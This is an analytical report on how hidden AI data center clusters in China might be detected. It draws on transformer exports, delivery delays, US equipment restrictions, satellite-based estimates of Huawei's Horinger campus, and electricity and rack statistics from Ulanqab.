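The trillion yuan is weaker support than it looks, because the state-owned Bank of China planned to spread it over five years and across the whole AI industry, so only part of it would pay for data centers. Harris and Harris also acknowledge in a footnote that China would never announce such a policy, and that customers would blame the delays on high demand, competing rush orders or shipping problems. They don't suggest how to tell these causes apart, or how long a delay would have to be to count as mysterious.

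Longer waits are weak evidence of diversion if they are also common without it. Suppose an analyst sees a 20 percent chance that China is diverting equipment, and expects waits to lengthen in nine out of ten years with diversion and eight out of ten without it. Seeing longer waits should then raise the estimate only to 22 percent.

### Exports grew while China was building

China's transformer exports have kept growing, though exports should have slowed if the country were holding back equipment on a large scale. They rose by nearly 36 percent in 2025, to 64.6 billion yuan. CCTV News reports 64.2 billion yuan in the first ten months of 2026, up 23 percent on the same months of 2025. At the same monthly rate, the total for 2026 would be about 77 billion yuan.

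These figures are in yuan, so they reflect rising prices as well as changes in volume. *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that American transformer prices rose about 80 percent in five years, which is about 12 percent a year. If Chinese export prices rose as fast, export volume still grew by about 21 percent in 2025 and 9 percent in 2026. Volume could have stayed flat in 2026 only if prices rose by more than 20 percent that year.

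China was meanwhile building clusters quickly, in Ulanqab and elsewhere. Its domestic transformer market grew by more than 20 percent in 2025, according to HK01. A planner at the China Electricity Council told the business news service Yicai that the country's computing would use at least 100 billion kWh more each year until 2030, equivalent to adding 11 GW of constant load a year. If one transformer in five is a spare, this would require about 28 million kVA of transformers a year, or 2 to 4 percent of national output. Chinese factories could evidently supply such growth and also export more.

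The record is therefore evidence against a large diversion of transformers, but it is a poor test for a small one, because nobody knows how much more China would have exported without one.

### How long a delay would a cluster cause?

A 1 GW cluster needs about 2.5 million kVA of transformers, by the earlier industry-wide calculation. If the cluster's order went to the front of the queue, it would delay every other customer by the time the factories took to fill it. Export customers would face a longer delay if the factories took all the capacity from exports to protect their Chinese customers. The last column below assumes that exports are 22 percent of output by volume, as they are by value.

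| Capacity of hidden clusters | Share of a year's national output | Delay if all customers share it | Delay if only exports suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 0.16–0.31% | about 1 day | 3–5 days |
| 10 GW | 1.6–3.1% | 6–11 days | 4–8 weeks |
| 30 GW | 5–9% | 2–5 weeks | 11–23 weeks |

A delay of a few days would be impossible to notice because TBEA quotes delivery times of three to six months. Even 10 GW of hidden sites, supplied entirely by diverting equipment from foreign customers, would add less than the three months between TBEA's shortest and longest delivery times. If exports are a smaller share of large transformer sales than of the whole industry's sales, the delays in the last column would be longer, but a government could avoid this by making Chinese customers wait too.

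Delays might be more noticeable to the customers of a single factory. HK01 describes a manufacturer in Nanchang with orders worth almost 700 million yuan, more than 90% of them for export. A large domestic order there would mostly delay deliveries to foreign buyers. A secret project would be harder to detect if it bought from a company such as China XD, which has a large domestic business and substantial inventory.

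The argument is stronger for generators. The 500 sets that would fully back up a 1 GW site equal about seven weeks of Weichai's sales to data centers in 2026. Waits for large Chinese generators lengthened during 2026, as Harris and Harris predicted, but orders from declared data centers in China and abroad were large enough to explain this. Foreign makers also had long order backlogs.

### Why else equipment arrives late

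Long waits for transformers began well before China's AI boom. American buyers of distribution transformers waited three to six months in 2019 and one to two years or more by 2024, according to US Department of Energy figures that Kizhakedath cites. *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) puts the usual wait for large transformers at 7 to 14 months before the pandemic and well over 24 months now.

Demand is the main reason for long delivery times. Between 2019 and 2025, American demand rose 116 percent for substation transformers and 274 percent for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid. The Department of Energy also blames aging grids and shortages of skilled workers and raw materials. American utilities add to the delays by ordering more than 80,000 varieties of distribution transformer, which makes it hard for factories to standardize. Wood Mackenzie's *Powering through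 uncertainty* also cites tariffs and storms.

Materials can also delay production, since a transformer is largely copper and steel, but their prices are a poor guide to waiting times. In April 2025, Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* noted that the price of grain-oriented steel had recently fallen by 60 to 70 percent. Later that year, buyers in the United States still faced waits of two to three years for large transformers.

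Comparing Chinese makers' delivery times with those of other makers would help rule out some of these causes. A worldwide shortage lengthens delivery times for all makers, whereas diverting Chinese equipment to domestic projects would first lengthen them for Chinese makers. Hitachi Energy, which has factories in many countries, had waits of up to 40 months for large transformers in early 2026, according to S&P Global. So far, Chinese transformer makers have still delivered faster.

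New factories could also hide a diversion of Chinese equipment from export to domestic use, if they shorten delivery times everywhere, including for Chinese exports. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* forecasts almost 200 million kVA of new annual transformer capacity worldwide in 2026, enough for 80 clusters of 1 GW each year, with the largest share in the United States.

### The American restrictions of August 2026

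On August 26, 2026, President Trump signed an order that could close much of the American market to Chinese equipment. The order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), concerns the high-voltage grid and the power stations that keep it reliable. Lawyers cite it as either Executive Order 14420 or 14421 because the White House and the Federal Register number it differently.

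The order rests mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block transactions with foreigners during a declared emergency. The Supreme Court had ruled earlier in the year against using this act for tariffs. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026), the new order is closer than tariffs to what the act expressly allows, and any lawsuit would probably depend on how the Department of Energy applies the order.

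The order doesn't ban any product outright. The department must first find that the equipment, or a component, software or service that goes with it, has ties to a covered country or company, and that the purchase poses an undue risk, such as sabotage or a cut in supply. According to *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* (Martin, 2026), there are 24 covered countries. Almost all the trade at stake is with China. The department has until December 24 to publish its rules.

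The equipment list includes substation transformers, high-voltage breakers, turbines, backup generators, batteries and some uninterruptible power supplies. The order covers lines of 69 kV and above but exempts local distribution. The department may also license individual purchases, approve vendors in advance or accept safeguards in place of a ban. It can require owners to isolate or remove equipment they installed before the order, but must first consider reliability and whether replacements are available.

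It is unclear how far the executive order reaches into a data center. Ben Boucher, an analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, told Latitude Media that on his first reading it stopped at the substation transformer (*Three questions left open by Trump's bulk power executive order*). That would still cover the main transformers of a large cluster. The administration is working on separate limits for Chinese data center equipment. UA.News reports that American technology companies object to the plan and have told officials they could need up to ten years to comply.

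Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, found support for protecting the grid, but other companies objected that the order restricts equipment based on where it comes from rather than what it can do.

Chinese makers played down the effect. In China Daily's *Chinese firms unfazed by US grid equipment curbs* (2026), Sieyuan said less than 30 percent of its revenue came from abroad, spread over more than 100 countries and regions. Jinpan, which makes transformers for use on customers' own sites, said its North American products fell outside the order. TBEA reported no material disruption. Listed companies have an incentive to reassure their shareholders, and Jinpan cannot be sure of its exemption until the rules are published.

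Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* (2026) puts the affected US imports at more than $22 billion since the start of 2025. China's transformer exports to the whole world came to only about $19 billion in nearly the same period, so much of the US total must be other equipment, such as batteries.

### Chinese equipment in American data centers

American utilities have largely avoided Chinese suppliers since a similar order in 2020, which the government never fully carried out. Boucher finds that data center companies, by contrast, buy large Chinese transformers to shorten their waits, and that American imports of these transformers have quadrupled since 2023. If China had been holding back equipment from its AI competitors, these companies should have been among the first affected.

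One of them was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Oligarch Watch's *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* used American customs records to trace at least eight shipments of Chinese transformers to the xAI affiliate that manages the Colossus data center in Tennessee. The records list 2,218 tonnes of oil-filled transformers in 1,069 packages, some of them rated above 10,000 kVA.

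This is a best case for procurement-based monitoring, because a reporter found the buyer, the type of equipment and the likely site without help from xAI, which had not publicized the purchase. The capacity is harder to work out, since at typical weights 2,218 tonnes might be anywhere from 900 to 1,800 MVA. The packages average only two tonnes each, so many of them probably held radiators and other parts, and counting each package as a transformer would give far too high a total. Chinese analysts can buy the same kind of data about American clusters, but customs records don't cover transformers shipped within China, such as from Changzhou to Inner Mongolia.

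Harris and Harris worry that Chinese equipment could contain back doors for sabotage, and they treat it as known that some Chinese transformers have contained them. The public evidence for this is thin. In 2019, American authorities seized a Chinese transformer bound for a Colorado substation, but their reasons are still classified.

Export sales continued after August 2026. Four weeks after Trump signed the order, Sanxing, a maker of meters and transformers in Ningbo, announced a $132 million contract to supply transformers for the energy storage system of an American data center. According to Yicai Global's *China's Sanxing Hits Limit-Up on Bagging USD132 Million Equipment Deal* (2026), the company did not disclose the customer, the ratings, the number of units or the delivery schedule. The transformers' capacity is hard to estimate from the contract price. At China XD's average price,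 $132 million would buy the main transformers for about seventeen 1 GW clusters, far more than one site's batteries would need. Sanxing must be charging much more per kVA, because its units are smaller, American prices are higher, or both.

Jereh, a Chinese oilfield equipment company, has signed five contracts worth $2.2 billion since November 2025 to supply gas turbine generators to American data centers. Chinese companies were evidently still willing to sell power equipment to China's main competitor in AI.

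### What foreign buyers can see of the factories

Besides learning delivery dates, foreign customers can see how busy a factory is, because buyers of large transformers usually send engineers to watch the final tests. These engineers can sometimes also see whose equipment is next in line. Some European customers have paid a 20 percent premium, or the full price in advance, to secure a production slot, according to GMT8 Press' *China's Transformers Are Being Snapped Up Worldwide* (2026). If the factory gives their slot to someone else, these customers will want to know why.

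A late delivery on such a contract would be better evidence than a long quoted delivery time for a new order. Demand from any buyer can lengthen quoted times, but a factory that has accepted an order has already set aside time for it and may owe a penalty for delivering late. If several Chinese makers missed delivery dates for the same type of transformer in the same months, while Korean and European makers met theirs, an analyst would have good reason to ask what had displaced the orders. The cause could still be a new ultra-high-voltage line, and the delays would not show where in China to look.

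If the American rules turn out to be strict, the United States will lose much of this information. Its data center companies would stop visiting Chinese factories, and its customs service would have fewer shipments to record. European, Middle Eastern and Latin American buyers would still purchase Chinese equipment, but Washington would have to ask them for information it can now get from its own companies.

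Losing American orders would also free capacity in Chinese factories. If those orders made up a tenth of China's transformer exports by volume, the factories could equip 7 to 14 GW of clusters without delaying other customers' orders.

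## Huawei's Horinger campus: estimating a cluster from satellite images

When a cluster's equipment is all ordered within China, satellite images are the most obvious evidence from inside the country to try, because anyone can buy them. Epoch AI used them to study Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Huawei is China's largest developer of AI chips, and the campus runs on Huawei's Ascend processors.

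Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that the Horinger campus has about 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity in operation. Epoch AI's database entry, *Huawei Horinger* (2026), lists 170 MW of IT power in August 2026. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI clusters in China, but it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

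### Finding the campus and its AI buildings

Epoch AI could learn of this campus without satellite images because Huawei had announced it, as the Spanish technology site Xataka points out, and officials held a ceremony before land clearing began in October 2023. Most sites in the database come from similar announcements, news reports, other databases or social media. If these sources give only a city or county, the researchers look for cleared land in images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which are free and frequent but too coarse to show a cooling fan. They then buy sharper images of the likely places.

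Satellite images cost much less than any inspection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Epoch AI used seven high-resolution images for Horinger.

A campus that nobody had announced would be harder to find. Cottier and Bye searched China's major data center hubs and found only two other sites, VNET's campus in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu, that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Their search would miss a cluster built outside those hubs. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's operating AI computing capacity, but the true figure could be from 30 to 79 percent.

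Readers can easily overestimate how complete such a list is. According to Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* (2025), the 13 sites on the map held about 15 percent of AI computing, so some 85 percent was elsewhere. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, instead reported that obscure sites missing from the map held roughly 15 percent as of November 2025.

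The next task at Horinger was to find out which buildings held AI chips. The campus has three zones, West, South and North, with nearly identical three-story buildings. Floor area therefore doesn't show which ones hold the chips, but the roofs differ. In an image from August 18, 2026, two buildings in the South zone had many cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Of two buildings in the North zone, one had three towers and a few small chillers, and the other had no visible cooling.

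Cottier and Bye therefore left out the North zone, since modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average. The cooling there had not changed for at least six months, so installers were probably no longer adding to it. Huawei's documents support the AI interpretation for the other two zones. They describe "hypernode" servers, which link many chips and are meant mainly for training and running large models.

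This test works for a builder who wants an efficient cluster. A builder more concerned with secrecy could spread the chips thinly through buildings like those in the North zone, but this would require more floor space and longer cables.

### From fans to megawatts

The fans of cooling towers and air-cooled chillers are usually visible from above. Epoch AI's model takes the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it covers, and predicts how much heat the unit can remove. The researchers fitted the model to specifications for hundreds of cooling products. They then convert the result to IT power:

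IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is slightly more than 1, to allow for heat from sources other than the computing hardware. Google's seven towers in Omaha each have two fans 5.5 meters across, so the earlier estimate of their capacity is equivalent to about 15 MW per fan. The permit that confirmed that estimate gave a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, and the industry's standard conversion is 4.4 kW for every three gallons per minute.

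For Horinger, the model gives 286 MW of IT power across four buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South. This is the computing load the cooling could support if the buildings were full.

The same cooling unit can remove very different amounts of heat, depending on its fan speed and other operating conditions. According to product specifications, the real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. In two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right, and elsewhere its predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. That range somewhat understates the model's error, because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data. They also estimate that IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time,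 which gives a range of 204 to 400 MW for Horinger.

A bigger danger is mistaking one kind of equipment for another. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size, because the units were actually air-cooled condensers. At Horinger, towers and chillers stand on the same roofs, so an analyst has to classify each unit correctly. Any spare units would also inflate the estimate.

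### Dating the start of operation

A finished building with cooling equipment on its roof may still be empty, so Epoch AI looked for signs that the equipment was running. The most useful sign was a colored blur on the cooling fans. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning blade leaves colored "ghosts" in the image.

Another clue was what appeared to be water vapor, which Epoch AI saw above some of Building 1's towers on March 5, 2026. Building 4 had its towers by then but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. On May 12, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked in front, so Epoch AI counted it as operational.

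| Building | Zone | Operational by | IT power added (MW) | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 11, 2025 | 42 | 19,000 | 450 |
| 4 | South | May 12, 2026 | 45 | 22,000 | 490 |
| 5 | South | August 18, 2026 | 83 | 40,000 | 480 |
| 2 | West | December 22, 2026 (forecast) | 46 | 23,000 | 500 |
| 6 | South | February 17, 2028 (forecast) | 135 | 37,000 | 270 |

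The last three columns are calculated from Epoch AI's running totals. The power estimate for Building 5 is almost twice that for Building 4, presumably because the researchers measured more cooling on Building 5's roof.

Each date is that of the first image to show signs of operation, so the building may have started weeks earlier. Building 5 was almost complete on May 12 and running on August 18, so the campus's estimated computing capacity nearly doubled at some point in the 14 weeks between those images. An inspectorate that needed to know sooner could order images more often.

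None of these signs shows how heavily a building is being used. Fans also run during tests, and a few full racks need some cooling even in an otherwise empty hall. The absence of vapor also proves little, because a cooling tower's plume is easy to see on a cold day but may be invisible on a warm, dry one.

### From megawatts to chips

Cottier and Bye inferred the chip models from Huawei's sales, because satellite images can't show which chips are under a roof. They assumed that each building received the models Huawei sold four months before it opened. On that assumption, the first building has a mixture of the Ascend 910C and the older 910B, and the later ones have only the 910C. The three buildings in operation would then hold about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips.

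Judging by Huawei's disclosures, the 910C has about 76 percent of an H100's computing performance, which gives the total of 81,000 H100-equivalents. Cottier and Bye are 90 percent confident that the true number is between 36,000 and 141,000. Even the top of that range would be only an eighth of Colossus 2's computing performance.

They also compared the result with Huawei's production. By the end of March 2026 Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910C chips, and Horinger would have used about 11 percent of them. That share is plausible for one of the company's main sites, but the check is weak, because 5 or 20 percent would have seemed plausible too.

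Sources also disagree about the chip's performance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, who found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. If so, Horinger would have about 64,000 H100-equivalents, still well within the published range.

An observer who didn't know which company made a building's chips could make a much larger error. If the same 170 MW supplied chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the campus would have about 204,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei owns Horinger and makes its own chips, so it is easy to decide which chips to assume there. At an undeclared cluster with an unknown owner, smuggled Nvidia chips would be a real possibility.

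### Checking the estimate against the substation and generators

The substation and backup generators serve the same buildings as the cooling plant, so their capacities provide a check on the cooling estimate. According to Xataka, Epoch AI compared its result with 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the generators. Xataka does not specify whether these figures are facility power or have already been converted to IT power. The difference is large because a substation supplies the whole site, not just the computing equipment.

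| Evidence | Published figure (MW) | IT power if the figure is facility power (MW) | IT power if already converted (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling, four buildings | 286 | not applicable | 286 |
| Substation | 304 | 217–253 | 304 |
| Backup generators | 230 | 164–192 | 230 |

The middle column uses Epoch AI's usual ratios of facility power to IT power, 1.2 to 1.4. If the substation and generator figures are already IT power, the substation figure is within about 6 percent of the cooling estimate and the generator figure is 20 percent below it. If they are facility power, as such ratings normally are, the substation could not supply four full buildings, which would need 343 to 400 MW including cooling and losses.

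The cooling estimate could still be right. Epoch AI expects the four buildings to use only 216 MW of IT power, because it assumes that about a quarter of the racks are empty. The whole site would then draw 259 to 302 MW, just within the substation's capacity. The ratio of total power to IT power may also be lower than 1.2. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes that about 90 percent of the power at a 400 MW data center reaches the hardware. At that rate, 304 MW would support 274 MW of IT power.

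The generators are a looser check, because a cluster used for training can run without backup power for its full load. On either reading, they could not power all four buildings at full load.

Substations are harder to measure in China than in the United States. American substations usually stand in the open, where an analyst can count the transformers and estimate their size. Chinese ones are often inside a plain rectangular building with only the cables visible, so the analyst needs a planning document or has to judge the capacity from the incoming lines. The Federation of American Scientists gives ordinary reasons for putting substations indoors, including compact gas-insulated switchgear and noise reduction, so an indoor substation is not a sign of concealment.

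Satellite images also cannot identify who made the equipment. Epoch AI's account of the site names no supplier of transformers, switchgear, generators or chillers. For the bank data center in the same district, by contrast, Cummins itself published the number of generators and their total power. Huawei's purchases of generators and main transformers would not stand out in a manufacturer's accounts either. The campus's 230 MW of backup power would take about 115 generator sets of 2 MW, less than 2 percent of a year's demand from Chinese data centers, and its 304 MVA of main transformers would cost only 13 million yuan at China XD's average price.

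### What Chinese records added

Some of the most important numbers in the estimate came from Chinese documents. Epoch AI reduced the 286 MW of cooling capacity to 216 MW by multiplying it by about 76 percent, the reported rack occupancy rate for the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. It then subtracted Building 2, which was not yet running, to get 170 MW.

The occupancy rate is an average for the whole zone, which also contains ordinary data centers like the bank's. Huawei might fill its AI buildings faster, since it makes the chips, or more slowly if it runs short of them. If the three buildings in operation were full, they would have about 224 MW of IT power and 107,000 H100-equivalents.

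According to a local government announcement, the builder of Building 2 completed an acceptance filing around September 23, 2026, a step that comes shortly before a building enters use. Satellite images had already shown little construction activity in August. Epoch AI added three months for installing the servers to estimate a start date of December 22.

The forecast for Building 6 depends even more on published plans. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 AI processors and will use Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI applied the 76 percent occupancy rate again and expects 76,000 chips. It estimated the opening date by averaging two construction times. Earlier buildings on the campus took about two years from the start of the shell, and Epoch AI estimates 550 days for a similar building at Wuhu. In August 2026, satellite images could show only that Building 6 was under construction.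 A report that the campus might grow to 50 buildings remains unconfirmed.

Epoch AI calculates the published cost of $6.4 billion by multiplying the site's IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, a standard rate it uses wherever a data center is located, so the cost adds no evidence about the site.

A government that wanted to hide a cluster would not publish its completion filing or its planned number of processors. Analysts could still see the cooling equipment on the roof, but they would have to guess how full the building was and what it contained. They might find planning documents elsewhere, as they have for data centers in Xinjiang, but only if officials had failed to withhold them.

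### The dispute over satellite images

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought it was difficult to determine the number of chips, the type of chip and the power consumption from images.

The Federation concedes that ordinary satellite cameras cannot see chips or other indoor hardware, but argues that images can independently verify visible equipment and construction progress, and support broad estimates of capacity. Its two case studies, a data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and the original Colossus site, both found differences between company announcements and activity on the ground. For an observer of China, checking announcements might be the most valuable use of the images, since company and government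 statements would otherwise be the main source.

Epoch AI has been more confident. When it launched its public map in November 2025, Ben Cottier said it was hard to hide the "massive chillers" that keep the equipment from overheating. He argued that analysts could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins" by combining images with permits and hardware specifications. His colleague Jean-Stanislas Denain called cooling a reliable proxy for power demand. Epoch AI's view is not fully independent of the Federation's study, whose author had worked on the map.

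The Horinger case supports Heim and Pilz on chips, because the images showed neither the type nor the number of processors, and Cottier and Bye needed sales estimates for both. The skeptics seem too pessimistic about power. An estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 is good enough to tell a 200 MW site from a 20 MW one, though not to enforce a precise limit. But it only estimates how much power the building could use. The images don't show how much it actually uses, which matters if an agreement restricts running a cluster rather than building one.

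The narrow margins also depend on conditions that are less common in China. American data centers normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the permits often list the number of generators and the power of each. Researchers in the United States sometimes also use video and thermal images from drones, but a foreign inspectorate would need permission to fly drones over Inner Mongolia.

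Whether chillers are hard to hide depends on the data center's design. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. A government willing to pay for extra space could still use it, or put a modest cluster in an existing factory. The Federation's study covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller data centers may occupy existing buildings without a recognizable layout.

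### More power for the same computing

American export controls keep Huawei from using the most advanced manufacturing processes, so its chips need more energy for each calculation. A cluster built with them therefore needs more cooling, more backup power and larger transformers to do the same computing, which makes it easier to see in satellite images.

Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of the 910C chips, about five times as many as Nvidia's 72-chip system. Each 910C has about a third of the performance of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, so the whole system has nearly twice the output of Nvidia's. Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as Huawei's, according to Xataka, which cites SemiAnalysis.

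Epoch AI's site estimates give the same ratio. Colossus 2 has about 946 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is 5.6 times Horinger's 170 MW, but Colossus 2 has 14 times the computing capacity. It therefore has about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, roughly 2.5 times Horinger's 476.

| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | IT power with Horinger's chips | IT power at Colossus 2's efficiency | 2 MW generators for full backup, Horinger's chips | 2 MW generators for full backup, Colossus 2's efficiency |
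|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 MW | 0.8 MW | 2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 21 MW | 8 MW | 14 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 210 MW | 83 MW | 137 | 54 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,100 MW | 830 MW | 1,370 | 540 |

The generator counts assume that facility power is 1.3 times IT power and exclude spare generators. A cluster of older H100s would fall in between. By the earlier calculation, 100,000 H100s need about 170 MW of facility power, while Horinger's chips would need about 270 MW to provide the same computing power.

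The factor of 2.5 applies most directly to the cooling and electrical equipment, while the number of buildings depends on how densely the builder packs the racks. At Horinger, each of the three smaller AI buildings has cooling for roughly 60 MW. Chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 could match the campus's present computing capacity using 68 MW, so slightly more than one such building would replace the three now in operation.

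Less efficient chips also reduce how much computing a builder can hide at a site below a given size. If outsiders could reliably recognize only sites with at least 50 MW of IT power, a builder could hide up to 24,000 H100-equivalents at one location with Horinger's chips, or 60,000 with the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2.

These figures are less precise than they look. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the VNET site, which also uses the 910C, has 123,000 H100-equivalents and 221 MW. That is 557 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 17 percent more than at Horinger. Horinger's few older chips can explain only part of the difference. The rest must come from different assumptions about how much power each chip and its supporting hardware need.

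Huawei's disadvantage in energy efficiency may grow before it shrinks. In Epoch AI's forecast for Building 6, the new Ascend 950 chips provide only about 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 365 MW of IT power. This measure counts only peak 8-bit calculations, so the new chips could still be better at work that depends on fast memory. According to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's future chips, Huawei plans to make up for its older manufacturing processes by stacking circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip built this way won't arrive until 2030.

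## Ulanqab: what electricity figures, job advertisements and reporters reveal

Unlike the satellite images of Horinger, electricity statistics measure how much power data centers actually use. Officials publish them in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, which has fewer than 2 million people and lies about 350 km northwest of Beijing. The city is now China's largest base for AI computing, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Companies there also advertise jobs and let reporters visit, so Ulanqab is a good place to test what these domestic sources can add.

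### Planned, built and operating capacity

Huawei discussed a data center in Ulanqab as early as 2013, and Apple agreed to build one in 2018. By the autumn of 2026, companies had signed contracts for 109 projects in the city's Chahar High-Tech zone, worth more than 700 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging as a computing*. Because a signed project may be years from completion, construction is a better measure of current activity. An official of the zone counted 22 projects under construction with nearly 30,000 workers, or about 1,400 per project, according to a Xinhua report in Global Times.

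Local authorities count 720,000 server racks built, 460,000 of them in operation. Chinese statistics usually count "standard racks" of 2.5 kW, which would mean about 1.8 GW built and 1.15 GW operating. The figures can't refer to 100 kW AI racks, because 460,000 of those would draw 46 GW. More than a third of the built capacity was therefore not yet in use.

The opening of Envision's Galaxy Campus shows how easily readers can confuse planned and operating capacity. Global Times (2026) reported that the campus of Envision, a Chinese maker of wind turbines and batteries, was "completed and put into operation" on August 6, 2026, with a planned capacity of 2 GW and room for 1 million AI chips. But Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* reports that only a first phase of 120 MW, or 6 percent of the planned capacity, opened. At Envision's ratio of one chip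 for every 2 kW, this phase could hold about 60,000 chips.

| Site | Planned | Built or operating |
|---|---|---|
| Envision Galaxy | 2 GW in all, including 800 MW of IT power by the end of 2027 | 120 MW built |
| VNET Bayin | 700 MW of IT power by late 2027 | 221 MW of IT power operating (estimate) |
| DeepSeek | About 1 GW (press reports) | No figure published |
| All data centers in the zone | 109 projects signed | About 1.8 GW built, 1.15 GW operating (from rack counts) |

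The VNET figures come from Epoch AI, which names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the likely user but calls this speculative. Envision has not named the two customers for its first phase. An observer can therefore learn a good deal about a campus without finding out whose AI runs there.

The city's official computing capacity is harder to interpret because the authorities don't specify the precision of the calculations. They give a figure of 190,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). If they mean 8-bit calculations, the city has about 96,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Epoch AI estimates for the VNET campus alone. If they mean 16-bit calculations, which chips perform about half as fast, the city has about 192,000, and VNET has nearly two-thirds of them. Even that share is surprisingly large, because Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half of the city's data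 centers, though many of those may do little AI work.

### How the sites get their power

Most of the data centers draw at least some of their power from the public grid, through substations like those at other large sites. According to a state television report carried by the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Ulanqab belongs to the separate western Inner Mongolia grid. A company owned by the regional government runs this grid, so State Grid's tender awards give little information about new substations around the city.

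In some parts of China, grid work can take longer than building the data center, according to *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), a Bloomberg report from Ulanqab published in The Star. Caixin Global reports that a Chinese data center takes 6 to 12 months to build, and that a prefabricated one in Ulanqab takes 100 days to deliver. A builder in a hurry might therefore start the grid connection before the halls, which would give observers some warning.

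New data centers in the region must get more than 80 percent of their annual electricity from renewable sources, either directly or by buying certificates. Some operators have built their own supply. Centrin Data, for example, has 300 MW of wind and solar capacity and 45 MW of storage, connected to its data center by a dedicated 16 km line. It expects to use 848 million kWh of this power a year, an average of 97 MW, and takes the rest of its electricity from the public grid. The line and the wind farm are easy to see from above, but an analyst who took the 300 MW of generating capacity as the computing load could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

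Envision's first two phases, with an expected load of 240 MW, will have 420 MW of wind turbines and batteries that can supply power for four hours. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*, which summarizes a visit by SemiAnalysis in September 2026, reports that Envision wants wind to cover over 60 percent of the demand. This is plausible because turbines around Ulanqab average 35 to 40 percent of their maximum output over a year, so 420 MW of turbines would average 147 to 168 MW, or 61 to 70 percent of the load. The grid or other plants would have to provide the rest during long calm periods.

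Envision calls its combination of wind farms, power lines and storage the AI Power System. In one 5 MW hall, SemiAnalysis also saw solid-state transformers, which use power electronics to turn 10,000-volt alternating current directly into 800-volt direct current for the racks. These replace the ordinary distribution transformers, uninterruptible power supplies and rectifiers. The hall is a pilot, but Envision plans to use more of this equipment in later phases. If other builders follow, analysts who look for orders of the usual combination of data center equipment will find several items missing. The campus also has no central chiller plant.

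Individual loads may also become harder to see from outside because the Chahar zone is creating a "zero-carbon" park, in which the government develops wind and solar power and distributes it to all the computing centers. The land nearby could support about 10 GW of wind and solar. Measurements on the lines into the park would show the combined load of many companies, and only the park's manager would have each company's meter readings.

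Few documents name the makers of the electrical equipment. Envision supplies its own power system, and Xinyueda, a local company, makes server cabinets for ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. It ships about 200 a day, along with some air-conditioning equipment, but its customers are all over China. None of the reports on the building boom names the maker of the main transformers or high-voltage switchgear, even at sites whose owners were eager for publicity.

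### What 4.3 billion kWh can show

Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kWh in 2025, which works out to an average load of about 490 MW, including cooling and losses. The city expects the industry to use 9 billion kWh in 2026, which would raise the average above 1 GW.

| Load in Ulanqab | Electricity (billion kWh) | Average load (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, first half of 2025 (calculated) | 2.2 | 500 |
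| Computing, second half of 2025 (calculated) | 2.1 | 480 |
| Computing, first half of 2026 | 4.0 | 920 |
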